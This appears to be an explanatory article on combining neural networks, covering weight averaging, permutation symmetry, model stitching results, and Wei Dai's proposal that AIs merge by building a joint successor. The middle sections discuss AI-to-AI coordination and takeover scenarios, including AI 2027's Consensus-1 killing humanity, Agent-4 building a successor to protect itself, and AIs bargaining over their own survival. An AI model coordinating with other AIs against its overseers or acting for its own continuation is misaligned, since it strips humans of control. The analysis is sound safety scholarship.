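# Combining Neural Networks Across Different Architectures and Training Lineages

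## What it means to combine two trained networks

Combining neural networks means making one working system out of two or more networks that came from separate training runs. Developers routinely average several specialized copies of one model into a single model, or train a small model on the answers of a large one. It is harder to combine networks that different companies built with different designs and training data. It is an open question whether anyone could join such a pair, or whether the only option is to train a new model to replace both. If the original networks pursued different goals, the result might pursue both, one or neither.

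### Weights, activations and lineage

A neural network is a chain of layers, and each layer is a row of simple units, often called neurons. A unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. One common function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training changes the weights, of which large language models have billions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the training algorithm as adjusting the strength of the connections between units in response to mistakes until performance improves. A network's design and its learned weights together determine what it computes.

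A network's weights are fixed once training ends, but its activations, the numbers passing through its units as it processes an input, change with each input. A layer's representation is the pattern of activations it assigns to each input. In an image model, the early layers may respond to edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers to whole faces or objects. Representations carry a great deal of information about what a model is doing, but a list of raw activations is opaque to a human reader, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) points out.

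A network's architecture is its design, including the kinds of layers it has, how many there are, and how wide they are. Most leading systems use some version of the transformer, which is built around "attention", a mechanism that picks out which parts of the input are relevant to which others. Two transformers can still differ in architecture. For example, one may have 32 layers and the other 64.

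Training begins from an initialization, a set of random weights. Pre-training on a very large amount of text, images or sound then produces a base model. Developers fine-tune the base model into an assistant or a specialized model by training it further on narrower material or with rewards for good answers. A model's training lineage is this whole chain of starting weights, data and training runs.

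Some researchers use "lineage" more strictly. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) defines it as the inheritance of weights only. Under this definition, a model that learned by copying another model's outputs does not share its lineage, even if the two behave alike. Models that do share a lineage can also behave differently.

### Three degrees of difference

Two networks are easiest to combine when they share a base model. Suppose a company fine-tunes one copy of its base model on legal documents and another on chemistry. Every weight in the legal model has a counterpart in the chemistry model, and because fine-tuning usually changes weights only a little, the counterparts still do much the same job. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the common starting point as an anchor that ties each unit to a particular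 role. If unit 17 of the fifth layer responded to dates in the base model, it probably still responds to dates in both fine-tuned models.

Two networks with the same architecture but different initializations have weight arrays of the same shapes, so their weights can still be averaged. But the random initialization influences which unit learns which function. Even if both networks trained on the same data, the function that unit 17 performs in one may be performed by unit 803 in the other, or shared among several units.

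When two networks differ in design, training data and developer, their weights no longer correspond one to one. Matching a layer of 4,096 units to a layer of 5,120 leaves 1,024 units without a counterpart. If the networks differ in depth, it is also unclear which layers to match. Language models from different developers often use different tokenizers, the schemes that cut text into the pieces a model reads and writes, so their inputs and outputs do not line up either. Song and Zheng list identical architecture among the preconditions for combining weights number by number, and they treat a theory of merging across architectures as an unsolved problem.

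Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) sort pairs of models into finer categories in *TokenPrint*, a method for tracing where a model came from. Some pairs have identical training data but no weights in common, some consist of a base model and its fine-tuned descendant, some come from successive generations at one developer, and some have "no documented relationship". The last label is deliberately cautious, because developers often disclose their training data incompletely, and models that look independent may have learned from much of the same text. Developers have also trained networks of quite different kinds on one public text collection. So when two rival companies' models resemble each other, shared data is always a possible explanation.

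### Why averaging the weights fails

The obvious way to combine two networks of the same shape is to average their corresponding weights. This often works for descendants of one base model, but it usually fails badly for separately trained networks. A network with two hidden units (units between the input and the output) is enough to show why.

Network A takes a number x. One hidden unit computes ReLU(x), the other computes ReLU(−x), and the output is the first minus the second. If x is 3, the units give 3 and 0, and the output is 3. If x is −2, they give 0 and 2, and the output is −2. Network A therefore always returns x. Network B is the same network with the two units swapped, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, so it also returns x.

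| | Weight into unit 1 | Weight into unit 2 | Weight out of unit 1 | Weight out of unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | x |
| Network B | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | x |
| Average of A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A and B agree on every possible input, yet their average always outputs 0, which no test of their behavior could have predicted.

The output is wrong everywhere between A and B, not only at the midpoint. Along the straight line from A to B, all four weights change at the same rate, and the network a fraction t of the way along outputs (1 − 2t)² times x. The output shrinks to x/4 a quarter of the way along, reaches zero halfway, and then returns to x at B. The error therefore rises from zero and falls back to zero. Researchers use the term "loss barrier" for the most that the error rises, on the straight line between two sets of weights, above the average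 of the two endpoints ("loss" is the measure of error that training tries to reduce).

The same thing happens in larger networks because a layer passes on a sum over its units, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. The formula for a network with one hidden layer of N units, as it appears in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026), is in essence

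output = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + a_Nσ(w_N·x + b_N)

Here w stands for a unit's incoming weights, b for a constant it adds, a for its outgoing weights and σ for a fixed function such as ReLU. Moving a unit's w, b and a together to another position in the layer does not change the network's output. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) credits this observation to Hecht-Nielsen in 1990.

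A network with L hidden layers of n units each has (n!)^L equivalent arrangements of its units, according to Song and Zheng. One layer of ten units has about 3.6 million orderings, and two such layers have about 13 trillion combinations. Random initialization doesn't favor any ordering, so two independent training runs will almost never arrive at the same one. Averaging the two networks then blends units that perform different functions.

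Doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weights out of it also leaves the network's output unchanged. Attention layers allow even more freedom. Zhao and colleagues show that any invertible matrix applied to one set of attention weights (the "queries") can be cancelled by a matching change in another set (the "keys"), which gives a continuous range of equivalent settings, while reordering gives only a finite list. Some methods try to undo the swapping before they average, and for A and B a single swap back would be enough. Two real networks are harder to combine because they need not be rearrangements of each other.

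Models with a common base mostly avoid the problem because their weights have not moved far apart. Song and Zheng show that if K is a limit on how sharply the loss curves, the loss of the averaged network exceeds the mean loss of its two parents by at most K/8 times the squared distance between the parents' weights. This bound can be low for closely related networks, but for networks from separate initializations it is usually too high to guarantee anything. Because it is only an upper bound, a large distance does not by itself prove that averaging will fail.

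### Other ways to join them

Stitching runs an input through the front layers of one frozen network, then uses a small trained layer to convert the resulting activations into a form that the back layers of another network can use. Weight alignment looks for matching units in two networks and reorders the units of one to match the other. Merging then combines the two sets of weights arithmetically into a single model. Distillation trains a new model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of one or more teachers. It doesn't require the models' weights or designs to match, and it leaves the teachers unchanged.

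The remaining option is to run both models side by side and combine their answers, which is called an ensemble. This works in the toy example, because the average of A's output and B's output is x. However, both models have to run every time, whereas a merged model takes no more compute to run than one of its parents. An ensemble also doesn't resolve any conflict between the models' aims. If one model outputs "sell" and the other outputs "hold", someone has to write a rule for choosing between them, and whoever writes it decides which aim prevails.

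### What a combination might keep

A combined system could preserve its parents' abilities, knowledge, or goals. Abilities are tasks the parents can do, such as translating or writing programs. Knowledge is the facts they can supply. A goal is whatever a system reliably acts to bring about, even if it isn't written down anywhere in the system.

Benchmarks cover abilities and knowledge reasonably well. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the score measures how often a model succeeded. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between what a system can do and what it tends to do, a distinction that benchmarks mostly leave out. The paper uses "propensities" for these tendencies, also called "dispositions", which are stable patterns in behavior such as a preference or a habit of refusing.

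Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) express the difference mathematically in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. In the standard model from educational testing, the chance of success on a task rises with ability and never falls, so a higher score can indicate more ability. With dispositions, success may require a level within some band, so their model multiplies a rising curve by a falling one. One of their examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average, at $15. A very timid system takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500. Both get the item wrong, so a pass rate doesn't distinguish between them, even though their dispositions are opposite.

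Many benchmark items do not measure dispositions. A merged model could match both of its parents on algebra and chemistry but differ from both in how it handles risk or a request to deceive someone.

Measuring goals directly would settle the matter, but nobody can yet do so reliably. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that no established method exists for attributing goals to AI agents. Behavior can mislead because an agent may lack the ability to achieve a goal it is pursuing, and an agent with quite different aims may behave well for as long as doing so serves them.

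*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a more basic difficulty in terms of beliefs, desires and actions. We can safely assume that a dog near unattended food wants the food, so we can infer what it believes from what it does. With a language model, both the beliefs and the desires are uncertain, and many combinations of the two fit the same behavior. For example, a model that assures a user that a faulty contract is sound may be trying to inform the user but have misread the contract, or it may have read the contract correctly and be trying to please the user.

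In practice, researchers measure dispositions across many situations and infer goals from whatever stays stable. They can easily infer too much. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticizes studies of AI scheming for describing models as willing or intending when the findings do not justify those words.

Goals are at least partly readable from a network's internals. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) locates activations in a coding model that encode the next step of its task, and moving them into another program makes the model carry out that step there. But the model appears to keep working out the step afresh from the instructions in its prompt, so this is a poor stand-in for a lasting goal that a merger might carry over. Philosophers also disagree about what counts as having a goal. On Daniel Dennett's view, attributing a goal can be justified by how well it predicts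 behavior, while Jerry Fodor held that a goal must be explicitly represented inside the system. Defining a goal by what a system reliably brings about amounts, for practical purposes, to adopting Dennett's view.

Better methods for studying the inner workings of models may soon matter more. Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, expects outputs and written reasoning to become a less reliable guide as models do more of their thinking without putting it into words.

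Goals are also harder to combine than abilities because they can conflict over the same decision. A model that knows French usually loses nothing by also knowing chemistry, but no model can both accept and refuse the same gamble. Preserving both parents' goals therefore means compromising between them, and what would make a compromise fair is itself disputed. Tests of whether a combined model inherited both parents' goals should use cases where the parents would have chosen differently, because where they agree, a model that follows both behaves the same as one that inherited the goals of only one.

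## The proposal that two AIs build a joint successor

Two AIs could combine without changing their own weights by building a third system to pursue a compromise between their goals. Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a post to an online mailing list about advanced AI, argued that AIs might prefer this to trading with each other. The argument applies whatever the AIs' internal design, but it assumes that each has a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number for how well it serves the AI's goals. It also assumes that each AI picks the action with the highest expected utility (the probability-weighted average utility of its possible outcomes).

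### Why merging might beat trading

Dai started with two companies that could both gain by working together. As long as they trade, they have to keep bargaining, enforcing contracts and forgoing some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these costs but adds agency costs, the expense of getting managers and employees to act in the owners' interest.

Two AIs have the same options, but merging could be much easier for them. They would build a third AI that maximizes a weighted average of their utility functions, then give it all their information and physical assets. The new AI would have no interests apart from that average, so the parents would only need to verify it once, during construction, and nobody would have to supervise it afterward. Dai thought this would be much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running. If so, a whole society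 of AIs might merge voluntarily into a "singleton", a single agent with no rivals.

In symbols, if U_A and U_B are the parents' utility functions and w is a weight between 0 and 1, the successor maximizes

U = w·U_A + (1 − w)·U_B

Suppose A and B each control 50 units of resources and each uses 10 to guard against the other, leaving 40 for its own goal. Suppose also that returns diminish, so that x units are worth √x to either of them. Separately, each gets a utility of about 6.3. A successor that weights the two goals equally can use all 100 units, and it maximizes its own utility by splitting them evenly. Each goal then gets 50 units, worth about 7.1. Both parents benefit as long as building and checking the successor takes fewer than the 20 units they were using to guard against each other.

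They still have to agree on the weights, which is hard because a utility function has no natural scale. Doubling every number in A's function doesn't change what A prefers or does. But if w stays at one half, the successor in this example would now give 80 units to A's goal and 20 to B's. Each party therefore has a reason to exaggerate how much it cares. A merger can spare the parents the work of enforcing deals, but they still have to negotiate one large deal at the start.

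Dai restated the idea in 2019 and drew two consequences from it. The first answered the economist Robin Hanson, who had argued that people could live comfortably among far more capable machines if the machines kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected human property. Dai replied that AIs able to merge would not need such laws. The second consequence, for safety work, was that an AI designed to let humans shut it down or change it probably couldn't merge with an AI that lacked this feature, and so might lose out to AIs that were free to merge. One critic responded that the ability to coordinate would probably grow gradually, and that current AIs cannot merge in this way at all.

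### Checking the successor

The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) depicts a merger of this kind in one of its two endings. It is fiction, written as a concrete forecast of how superhuman AI might arrive. An American AI, Agent-5, and a Chinese one, DeepCent-2, have different goals, and neither has the goals its makers intended. In 2029 the two countries agree to replace them with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to value the flourishing of both nations. But it inherits the distorted values of both systems and later kills nearly all of humanity.

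*AI 2027* explains how the parties might enforce such a merger, though a story can't show that the merger would work. The successor gradually replaces the old systems on both sides. If one side breaks the deal when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already runs the successor, as well as all of its adversary's. Neither side then needs to trust the other's goodwill. *AI 2027* expects this monitored handover to be tricky. It also says that building an AI that reliably carries out a treaty is impossible today, but predicts that it will become easy if researchers learn to align superintelligent systems.

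Gatlen, in *AI 2027 Response*, doubts that verification would work between unequal parties. If Agent-5 is much more capable than DeepCent-2, then DeepCent-2 has no good way to tell whether Agent-5 has hidden something in the design. Gatlen compares this to the lemon problem in economics, named after used cars whose faults only the seller knows about. DeepCent-2 would want better terms to make up for the risk, perhaps better than Agent-5 would grant. This seems to me the weakest point in the claim that one check is enough, because the check's value is limited by how well the less capable party can carry it out.

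A 2026 follow-up, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, gives Consensus-1 a more limited job. Three AIs keep their separate goals and agree to divide up space, with half going to one and a quarter to each of the others. They design Consensus-1 to enforce the division, though even in the story they are not entirely confident that they have built the agreement into its goals. Such an enforcer needs only a reliable commitment to the agreement, not a blend of its designers' values, and the designers survive to pursue their own aims.

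### Goals that exclude each other

Less than two months after the original post, *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) pointed out a problem with it. In its example, one AI's only goal is to turn at least 60% of the reachable universe into paperclips, and another's is to turn at least 60% of it into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it doesn't. At most one can succeed, and both fail if they fight a ruinous war or take half the universe each. They have good reason to cooperate, but a weighted average of their utility functions may not help them do it.

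Suppose a successor could reach A's goal with probability 0.9 or B's with probability 0.8, and gives the two goals equal weight.

| What the successor does | A's chance of success | B's chance of success | Successor's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues A's goal | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Pursues B's goal | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Flips a fair coin to choose | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.425 |

The successor will pursue A's goal every time. B gets nothing, so B should refuse the merger if it has any chance of succeeding without it. B would still get nothing if the probabilities were closer, such as 0.81 and 0.80. Changing the weights doesn't produce a compromise. If A's weight is above 8/17, or about 0.47, the successor always pursues A's goal, and below that it always pursues B's.

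The coin flip gives both parties a reasonable chance, but a successor that weights their utility functions equally won't choose it, because a mixture of two options can never have a higher expected utility than the better of the two. Dai concluded that two AIs that are rational by the standards of decision theory might be willing to merge only into an AI that isn't rational by those standards.

One proposed repair is to flip the coin before building the successor. Both AIs give up control of their resources, a coin they both trust picks a winner, and the successor gets only the winner's utility function. The successor can then be an ordinary maximizer, because the coin was flipped before it existed. Before the flip, A has a 0.45 chance of reaching its goal and B has a 0.40 chance, as in the last row of the table.

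The parties have to hand over their resources before the lottery is drawn. Suppose A would win a war 90% of the time, and B offers it a lottery with the same odds to spare them both the damage. If A keeps its forces, it can enter the lottery and, in the 10% of cases where it loses, fight anyway. A would then win 99% of the time, and B would have been better off not making the offer.

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) includes essentially the same coin flip in a formal model of two parties who build a machine to act for them both. At or before its first action, the machine can use stored random numbers to choose a policy once and for all. Given this, Critch proves that a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it maximizes some weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities. (Pareto optimal means that no other policy would be better for one party without being worse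 for the other.) This is consistent with the example above, because when A's weight is 8/17, all three rows of the table tie and the coin flip does maximize the weighted sum. But the sum gives no reason to prefer the coin flip to the other two rows, so the parents would have to write it into the agreement themselves.

A fair coin may also be unacceptable to a party that has better odds without a deal. Suppose A would defeat B 70% of the time, and could then reach its goal with probability 0.9. Its chance of success is 0.63 if it fights and 0.45 if it accepts the coin flip, so it should fight. The parties could load the coin 70 to 30 in A's favor, but this only matches what each would expect from fighting. A lottery can benefit both only if a fight would destroy something they both value, or might destroy them both.

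Gatlen works through a case like this with the two AIs from *AI 2027*, but has them hold a lottery instead of building a joint successor. Suppose that open conflict would destroy both AIs half the time, while Agent-5 would win 40% of the time and its Chinese rival 10%. A lottery that deleted the Chinese AI with probability 80% and Agent-5 with probability 20% would double each side's chance of surviving and keep their relative odds the same. But on these numbers, any lottery that gave Agent-5 between a 40% and a 90% chance of surviving, including a fair coin flip, would be better for both than fighting, so they would still have a wide range to bargain over. Gatlen's main worry is enforcement, because no third party is powerful enough to make sure that the loser is deleted.

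Both parties have a fair chance before the draw in either lottery, but the system that runs afterwards has the goals of only one of them, so I would not describe either lottery as combining two sets of goals.

### When the parties disagree about the facts

Differences in belief can also prevent a merger. In another of Dai's examples, two AIs find a safe with a combination lock, and it costs $1 to try a combination. The contents are worth 3 units of utility to each AI, and the best other use of the dollar is worth 2. Each AI is 90% sure of a different combination. If they stay separate, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from trying its combination, so each tries. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance and expect only 1.35 from trying either one, so it would leave the safe alone. Both AIs foresee this, so they refuse to merge.

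The original proposal has this flaw because Dai suggested averaging the parents' beliefs as well as their utilities. Critch's theorem shows that a Pareto-optimal machine instead uses A's beliefs to judge how well an action serves A, and B's beliefs to judge how well it serves B. In the safe example, it could try both combinations.

The theorem also has a stranger implication, which is that the weights can't stay fixed. At each step the machine acts to maximize

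w_A · P_A · E_A[U_A] + w_B · P_B · E_B[U_B]

Here w_A and w_B are the weights the parties agreed on at the start. P_A is the probability, under A's beliefs, of everything the machine has observed so far, given its actions, and E_A[U_A] is the utility A would now expect. The terms for B are defined the same way. Whichever party predicted the observations better gains influence over what the machine does next.

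Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and A assigns a 90% probability to rain tomorrow while B assigns 30%. If it rains, the machine multiplies A's weight by 0.9 and B's by 0.3, which makes A's weight three times B's. After three such days in a row, the ratio is 27 to 1. If the first day is dry instead, the multipliers are 0.1 and 0.7, and B's weight becomes seven times A's.

Both parties prefer this arrangement in advance. Suppose the machine will hand out 100 units of some resource once the weather is known, and each party values every unit equally. An even split gives each of them 50. If instead A gets everything when it rains and B gets everything when it doesn't, A expects 90 units and B expects 70, each by its own beliefs. In effect, the parties bet their future shares of the compromise on their forecasts, and each thinks it is getting the better of the other. *Servant of Many Masters*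 (2017), which develops the same result, compares this to two people betting on a piece of trivia that has no bearing on any decision.

Introducing an interview with Critch, Filan (2020) says that unless the machine favors the preferences of whoever's beliefs were more accurate, both parties would prefer some other machine. This result assumes that each party knows what the other believes and doesn't change its own beliefs in response. If the parties have the same beliefs, the multipliers are always equal and the weights never change. This gives the ordinary weighted average that the economist John Harsanyi had recommended for combining people's interests.

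This is a drawback for two AIs that want their goals to survive. An AI that was confidently wrong about the world might sign an agreement that gave its goal half the weight, then find some years later that the successor was giving that goal almost none, even though nobody had cheated.

### Finding a utility function inside a neural network

The scheme assumes that each AI has a utility function it can hand over. In the 2019 discussion, a critic objected that a trained network may not have one in any usable form. Even if an advanced AI behaves as though it is maximizing a utility function, its weights may encode that function in a way that is difficult to write down. Gatlen thinks that a model's values are fused with its entire architecture, and gives a 90% chance that extracting and transplanting Agent-5's values with over 99% accuracy would take Agent-5 itself more than a year. Gatlen labels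 this number as intuition, and there seems to be little else to base it on at present.

Dai replied that nobody needs to write the function down. It might be enough to isolate the part of each network that encodes it and build a system that optimizes a weighted average of the two parts' outputs. If A's part scored an outcome at 7 and B's part scored it at 3, equal weights would give it a 5. Dai conceded that the AIs would probably have to look inside the two parts to bargain over the weights.

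This reply depends on a technical result that nobody has yet shown. Each network must contain a part that encodes its values, someone must be able to find it and cut it out, and it must still work when attached to something else. The last requirement is difficult because a part taken from the middle of network A takes A's activations as input, not a description of an outcome in English. A successor would have to produce activations in A's format for one part and in B's format for the other, or translate between them. Experiments that join pieces of separately trained networks can test whether such translation is possible. They can't settle whether values can be transplanted, because a piece that helps to recognize images or predict text may be much easier to transplant than one that encodes a goal, if any piece does. The activations that Sen Sharma and colleagues moved between programs encoded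 only the next step of a task.

Dai also expected competition to favor AIs whose utility functions are easy to separate. If such AIs were nearly as capable as the rest, they could merge with one another and outcompete those that couldn't. AIs that improve themselves might end up with an explicit utility function anyway, since it might protect them against manipulation and gradual drift in their values. Experiments on today's models provide little evidence about this forecast, because it concerns which kinds of AI will eventually win out. The forecast also depends heavily on the assumption that AIs with separable utility functions would be nearly as capable as others. For now, human developers choose the designs, and the most capable systems they have produced are trained networks with no separate component for goals.

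Finally, Dai suggested that AIs without utility functions could merge by negotiating and then jointly building a successor whose values are a compromise between their own. The nearest human equivalent might be having and raising children together, though Dai expected AIs to find it much easier and need far fewer resources. I find this the most plausible of the three replies because it doesn't require extracting anything from the parents' weights. But the parents would need a way to give the successor the values they had agreed on, and it is a separate question whether training can do that reliably.

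It also gives up much of what made the original argument attractive. Dai's 2008 case for merging depended on the parents being able to verify once that the new AI would optimize an agreed function. Without such a function, they have to judge the successor from its behavior and whatever they can read of its internals. They may also want to keep watching it after it takes over, which could bring back the supervision that the merger was supposed to avoid.

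The parents would also need to know their own goals. In *AI 2027*, an earlier system called Agent-4 has this difficulty when it designs a successor alone, because it has a jumble of conflicting drives and can't easily say which are its real goals. It postpones the question by building a successor whose one goal is to keep Agent-4 safe. Two AIs negotiating a compromise couldn't both do that so easily. Dai thought that AIs with simple values, such as maximizing paperclips, would have an advantage both in building successors by negotiation and in adopting explicit utility functions, and considered this bad news for AI risk.

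## Model stitching: joining the front of one network to the back of another

Dai suggested cutting the value-encoding part out of one network and attaching it to another, which would require translating between the two networks' activations. Researchers have tried a simpler version of this translation, called model stitching, since 2014, mostly on image classifiers.

### How a stitch works

Call the network that supplies the front half A and the one that supplies the back half B. Both start out fully trained and stay frozen, meaning that no further training changes their weights. The researcher picks a layer in A and a layer in B. For an input x, A's front half produces a list of activations h. The small trained map between the halves, or stitching layer, usually has the form

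s(h) = Mh + c

where M is a matrix and c is a list of constants. B's back half takes s(h) in place of the activations that its own front half would have supplied. Training changes only M and c.

The two small networks whose average always outputs 0 are easy to stitch. When x is 3, A's hidden units produce (3, 0). B's outgoing weights are −1 and 1, so B outputs −3 if it receives this pair directly. If M swaps the two numbers first, B receives (0, 3) and correctly outputs 3. The same swap works for every other x.

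M doesn't have to be square, so the two layers can have different widths. If the first layer has 4,096 units and the second has 5,120, M has about 21 million entries, far fewer than the billions of weights in a large language model. In a transformer, researchers apply the same M to every token (a piece of text or a patch of an image). In a convolutional network, an older design for images, they apply it at every position in the image.

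Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, measure the cost of the join by the stitching penalty:

penalty = error of the stitched network − error of the intact network B

If B misclassifies 6% of images on its own and the stitched network misclassifies 9%, the penalty is 3 percentage points. A negative penalty means that B's back half works better with A's front half than with its own. The stitched network is usually compared with B because A's front half replaces B's, but anyone deciding whether to use it would also want to know whether it is more accurate than A.

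The two common ways to fit the map are least squares and training on the task. For least squares, the researcher runs the same inputs through both networks, records A's activations aᵢ and B's activations bᵢ at the two chosen layers, and picks the M and c that minimize the sum of ‖Maᵢ + c − bᵢ‖² over all the inputs. This method needs no labels and has an exact solution. To train the map on the task, the researcher runs labeled examples through the whole stitched network and adjusts M and c to improve the final answers.

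The map has to be simple, because a powerful enough map could learn the task itself and make any two networks look compatible. As a check, Bansal and colleagues stitched the front of an untrained network to the back of a trained one. The penalty was high, especially when the join came late in the network, so their maps were not doing the task on their own.

### The early image experiments

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014). Their network B was AlexNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs. On its own, it got 43% of the test images wrong. They replaced its front layers with those of three other networks in turn, each similar but not identical in design. One was also trained on ImageNet, one on Places (a collection of scene photographs), and one on a mixture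 of the two. The table shows the percentage of ImageNet test images each stitched network got wrong.

| Join after | Front trained on ImageNet | Front trained on Places | Front trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| Layer 2 | 46 | 47 | 46 |
| Layer 3 | 46 | 50 | 47 |
| Layer 4 | 46 | 54 | 49 |
| Layer 5 | 50 | 65 | 52 |

Without a trained map, the error was above 99%, as expected if each network's units were in a different order. With a map, stitching at the first layer added no error for any of the three. At the fifth layer, it added 7 points for the ImageNet front and 22 for the Places front. Even the worst result, 35% of images correct, is far better than guessing among a thousand categories. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that the first layers are general-purpose and the later ones more specific to the task.

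Bansal and colleagues asked whether successful networks develop similar internals or each find their own solution. They trained pairs of networks from different initializations on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. The designs included several ResNets (convolutional networks with shortcuts between layers) and a vision transformer. They could stitch the members of each pair at every layer, with an accuracy penalty of at most about 3 points. Pairs whose members were trained on entirely separate images gave similar results.

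They also compared supervised networks, which learn from labeled images, with self-supervised ones, which learn from unlabeled images, for instance by giving similar activations to two crops of one photograph. For ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, the penalty for putting a self-supervised front on a supervised back was at most about 5 points. So quite different training methods produced compatible networks, at least within one design and one set of images.

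Some of the penalties were negative. A front half trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on only 10,000, and a front half from a wider network improved a narrower one. Another network was trained only to tell animals from objects, yet the first half of its layers worked about as well in a ten-category classifier as the classifier's own first half, so A's front half can evidently preserve distinctions that A's own task didn't require.

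In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) compared the two ways of fitting the map, training it on the task and using least squares. They again joined networks that differed only in initialization, using three convolutional designs. Two were trained on CIFAR-10 and the third, Inception V1, on photographs of faces with 40 labels. Maps trained on the task did well almost everywhere. In the worst case, after the first layer of a ResNet-20, the stitched network kept 80% of B's accuracy. Least squares did fairly well at many layers, but accuracy collapsed at several others.

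Least squares can fail in this way because it penalizes errors by their size, regardless of how much they affect B's output. That output may depend heavily on some combinations of activations and hardly at all on others, so a map can match most of the activations closely and still get the important combinations wrong. Training the map on the task mainly corrects the errors that affect the output.

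Csiszárik and colleagues also pushed most entries of M to zero to test whether each unit in B had a single counterpart in A. Accuracy fell, and with least squares it fell drastically once 80% to 90% of the entries were zero. A unit in B usually corresponds to a mixture of A's units, which is a problem for any method that only reorders units.

### Joining models from different developers

These networks were small, and most of the pairs shared a design and a dataset. In *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stitched four large vision models from rival developers: OpenAI's CLIP, Meta's DINOv2 and DINOv3, and Google's SigLIP 2. The models' training had little in common. According to the paper, CLIP was trained on about 400 million images paired with text from the web, and DINOv2 on about 142 million unlabeled images. The architectures were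 more similar, since all four are transformers and the two models used in the main experiments both have 24 layers.

The usual ways of fitting the map did badly when the join came early. Mai and colleagues joined DINOv2 to SigLIP 2 after layer 2 and trained the map on a satellite-image task, but the stitched model was right only 25.1% of the time. The intact models scored 46.7% and 53.5% with a simple classifier trained on their final activations. Training the map to match SigLIP 2's activations at the join worked better but still left errors, because a small mismatch can grow as it passes through the remaining 22 layers.

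To fix this, they first trained the map so that the stitched network's final activations matched those of the intact B for the same image, then trained it further on the task. This raised accuracy with the join at layer 2 to 51.7%. With the join at layer 22, accuracy reached 71.8%, well above either intact model.

Much of that gain came simply from adding a trainable layer. As a control, Mai and colleagues inserted the same kind of map into each model on its own at layer 22, and DINOv2 reached 69.9% and SigLIP 2 reached 68.9%. The stitched networks scored 71.8% in one direction and 72.2% in the other, about 2 points above the better control. Stitching also did better in most of their other comparisons, though in aircraft identification one stitched network scored slightly below its better control. The two models seem to have contributed somewhat different information, but the benefit of combining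 them was small.

Results also depended on which model went in front. When CLIP, the weakest of the four, was the front half, the stitched network usually failed to match the stronger model behind it. Stitching worked well when a stronger model was in front and CLIP was the back half. Mai and colleagues suggest that a weak front half loses information that later layers cannot recover.

Traft (2026), in *Bridging Large Gaps in Neural Network Representations with Model Stitching*, joined networks with different architectures. One example runs an image through the lower layers of a convolutional network, ResNet-50, and then through the upper layers of a transformer, Swin-Tiny. Its accuracy on ImageNet was close to that of the original networks. Traft also connected very low layers to very high ones. But these joins used larger, nonlinear maps, which can do more computation than a single matrix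 can. The results are good evidence that engineers can build a working hybrid of two designs, but weaker evidence that the designs had represented images in the same way.

### Why a working stitch doesn't show that two networks are alike

Bansal and colleagues took low penalties as a sign that good networks learn similar representations. If that is right, layers that do different jobs should be hard to stitch. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Model Stitching* by joining every layer of each of sixteen small ResNets, trained on CIFAR-10, to every layer of all sixteen. A late layer of one network could feed a much earlier layer of another and still give nearly 90% accuracy, though they had expected high accuracy only between layers at about the same depth.

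Hernandez and colleagues offered two explanations. The late layer may keep everything that B needs, which is plausible when the task is to pick one of ten categories, since the answer carries only about 3.3 bits. Or the map may send B activations that are unlike its usual ones but happen to produce the right answers. The researchers compared the maps' output with B's usual activations, but the differences were too small and inconsistent to settle the question.

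Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found strong evidence for the second explanation. They trained detectors to recognize whether a set of activations was typical of a given layer in B. When they trained the map on the task, the detectors could usually tell its output from B's normal activations, often perfectly, even though the stitched network was highly accurate. When they fitted the map by least squares instead, stitches with high accuracy also produced normal-looking activations.

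They also stitched networks to themselves. A sensible measure of similarity should rate a layer as most similar to itself. Least squares did so every time, but maps trained on the task did so for only 64% of layers in the ResNets and 24% in the vision transformers. The stitched network was often more accurate when the trained map joined two different layers than when it joined a layer to itself. These experiments used only image classifiers, and Balogh and Jelasity say it is unclear how general the problem is.

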